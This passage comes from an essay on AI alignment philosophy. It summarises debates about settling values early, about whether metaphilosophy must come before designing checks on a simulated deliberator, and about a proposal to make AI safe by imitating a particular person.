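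Someone also asked why the present is a better time to solve these problems than the future. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now better than those on simulated people, and that we agree more with our present values than with those our simulated selves may have. He concluded that we should settle questions about values early and leave technical ones for the simulation.

The point about pressures is convincing, but the point about present values would also have appealed to a slaveholder in 1800. And the designers need Ruth because they can't settle the questions about values themselves. It would be more reasonable to settle in advance only what is needed to protect her first few years. Ruth could then propose changes to the safeguards, which would take effect only if fresh copies of her approved them. This would give the first-day Ruth a lot of influence but leave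 less room for the designers' own preferences.

### Does philosophy have to come first?

Whoever designs the checks has to distinguish good philosophical arguments from bad ones, which is why Dai thinks metaphilosophy has to come first. A theory of what makes philosophical reasoning correct could in principle answer the charge that the checks build in their designers' values. A check based on such a theory would reject Ruth's conclusion because she had reasoned badly, whether or not the designers liked the conclusion.

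Dai could think of two forms this knowledge might take. The first was a set of instructions that people, or models of people, could follow to handle philosophical arguments safely, but ordinary language is vague and people have unknown weaknesses. The second was a set of algorithms for reasoning in a formal language, along with a way to translate philosophical problems into it. That seemed very far from anything people currently know how to do. Both would also need a justification that people could trust, and Dai wasn't optimistic about either.

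The question came up again in 2025, in a long debate over a proposal to make AI safe by training it to imitate a particular person very closely. The proposer thought human values were so complicated that working them out exactly would practically require running the person's mind. Dai objected that this assumes an answer to an unsettled philosophical question, which is whether there is a correct way to turn someone's emotions, habits and vague intuitions into definite preferences. Letting the person think may be the only way forward if no correct way exists, but if one does, a copy of the person might be unable to find it or might not want to look.

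The proposer replied that the plan would work either way as long as some of the copies figured out what they wanted, and that at worst the developers could choose the first few people for their philosophical competence. Dai pointed out that philosophical competence is highly correlated with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented and many people would oppose the plan. The objection about smuggled values therefore applies to the choice of deliberator too, because even selecting only for ability would influence what the AI eventually concludes about religion.

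Dai would prefer to pause AI development, probably for decades, until metaphilosophy is clearly solved, and then build an AI that is extremely good at philosophy to help with the rest. The proposer liked the idea of a long pause but doubted governments could sustain one as computing power became cheaper, and wasn't sure anyone could solve metaphilosophy. The proposer mainly wanted to prevent extinction, even if that meant wasting 10 or 20 percent of what the future could offer. Dai worried more that people with whole galaxies at their disposal might do terrible things, which could happen even if extinction were prevented.
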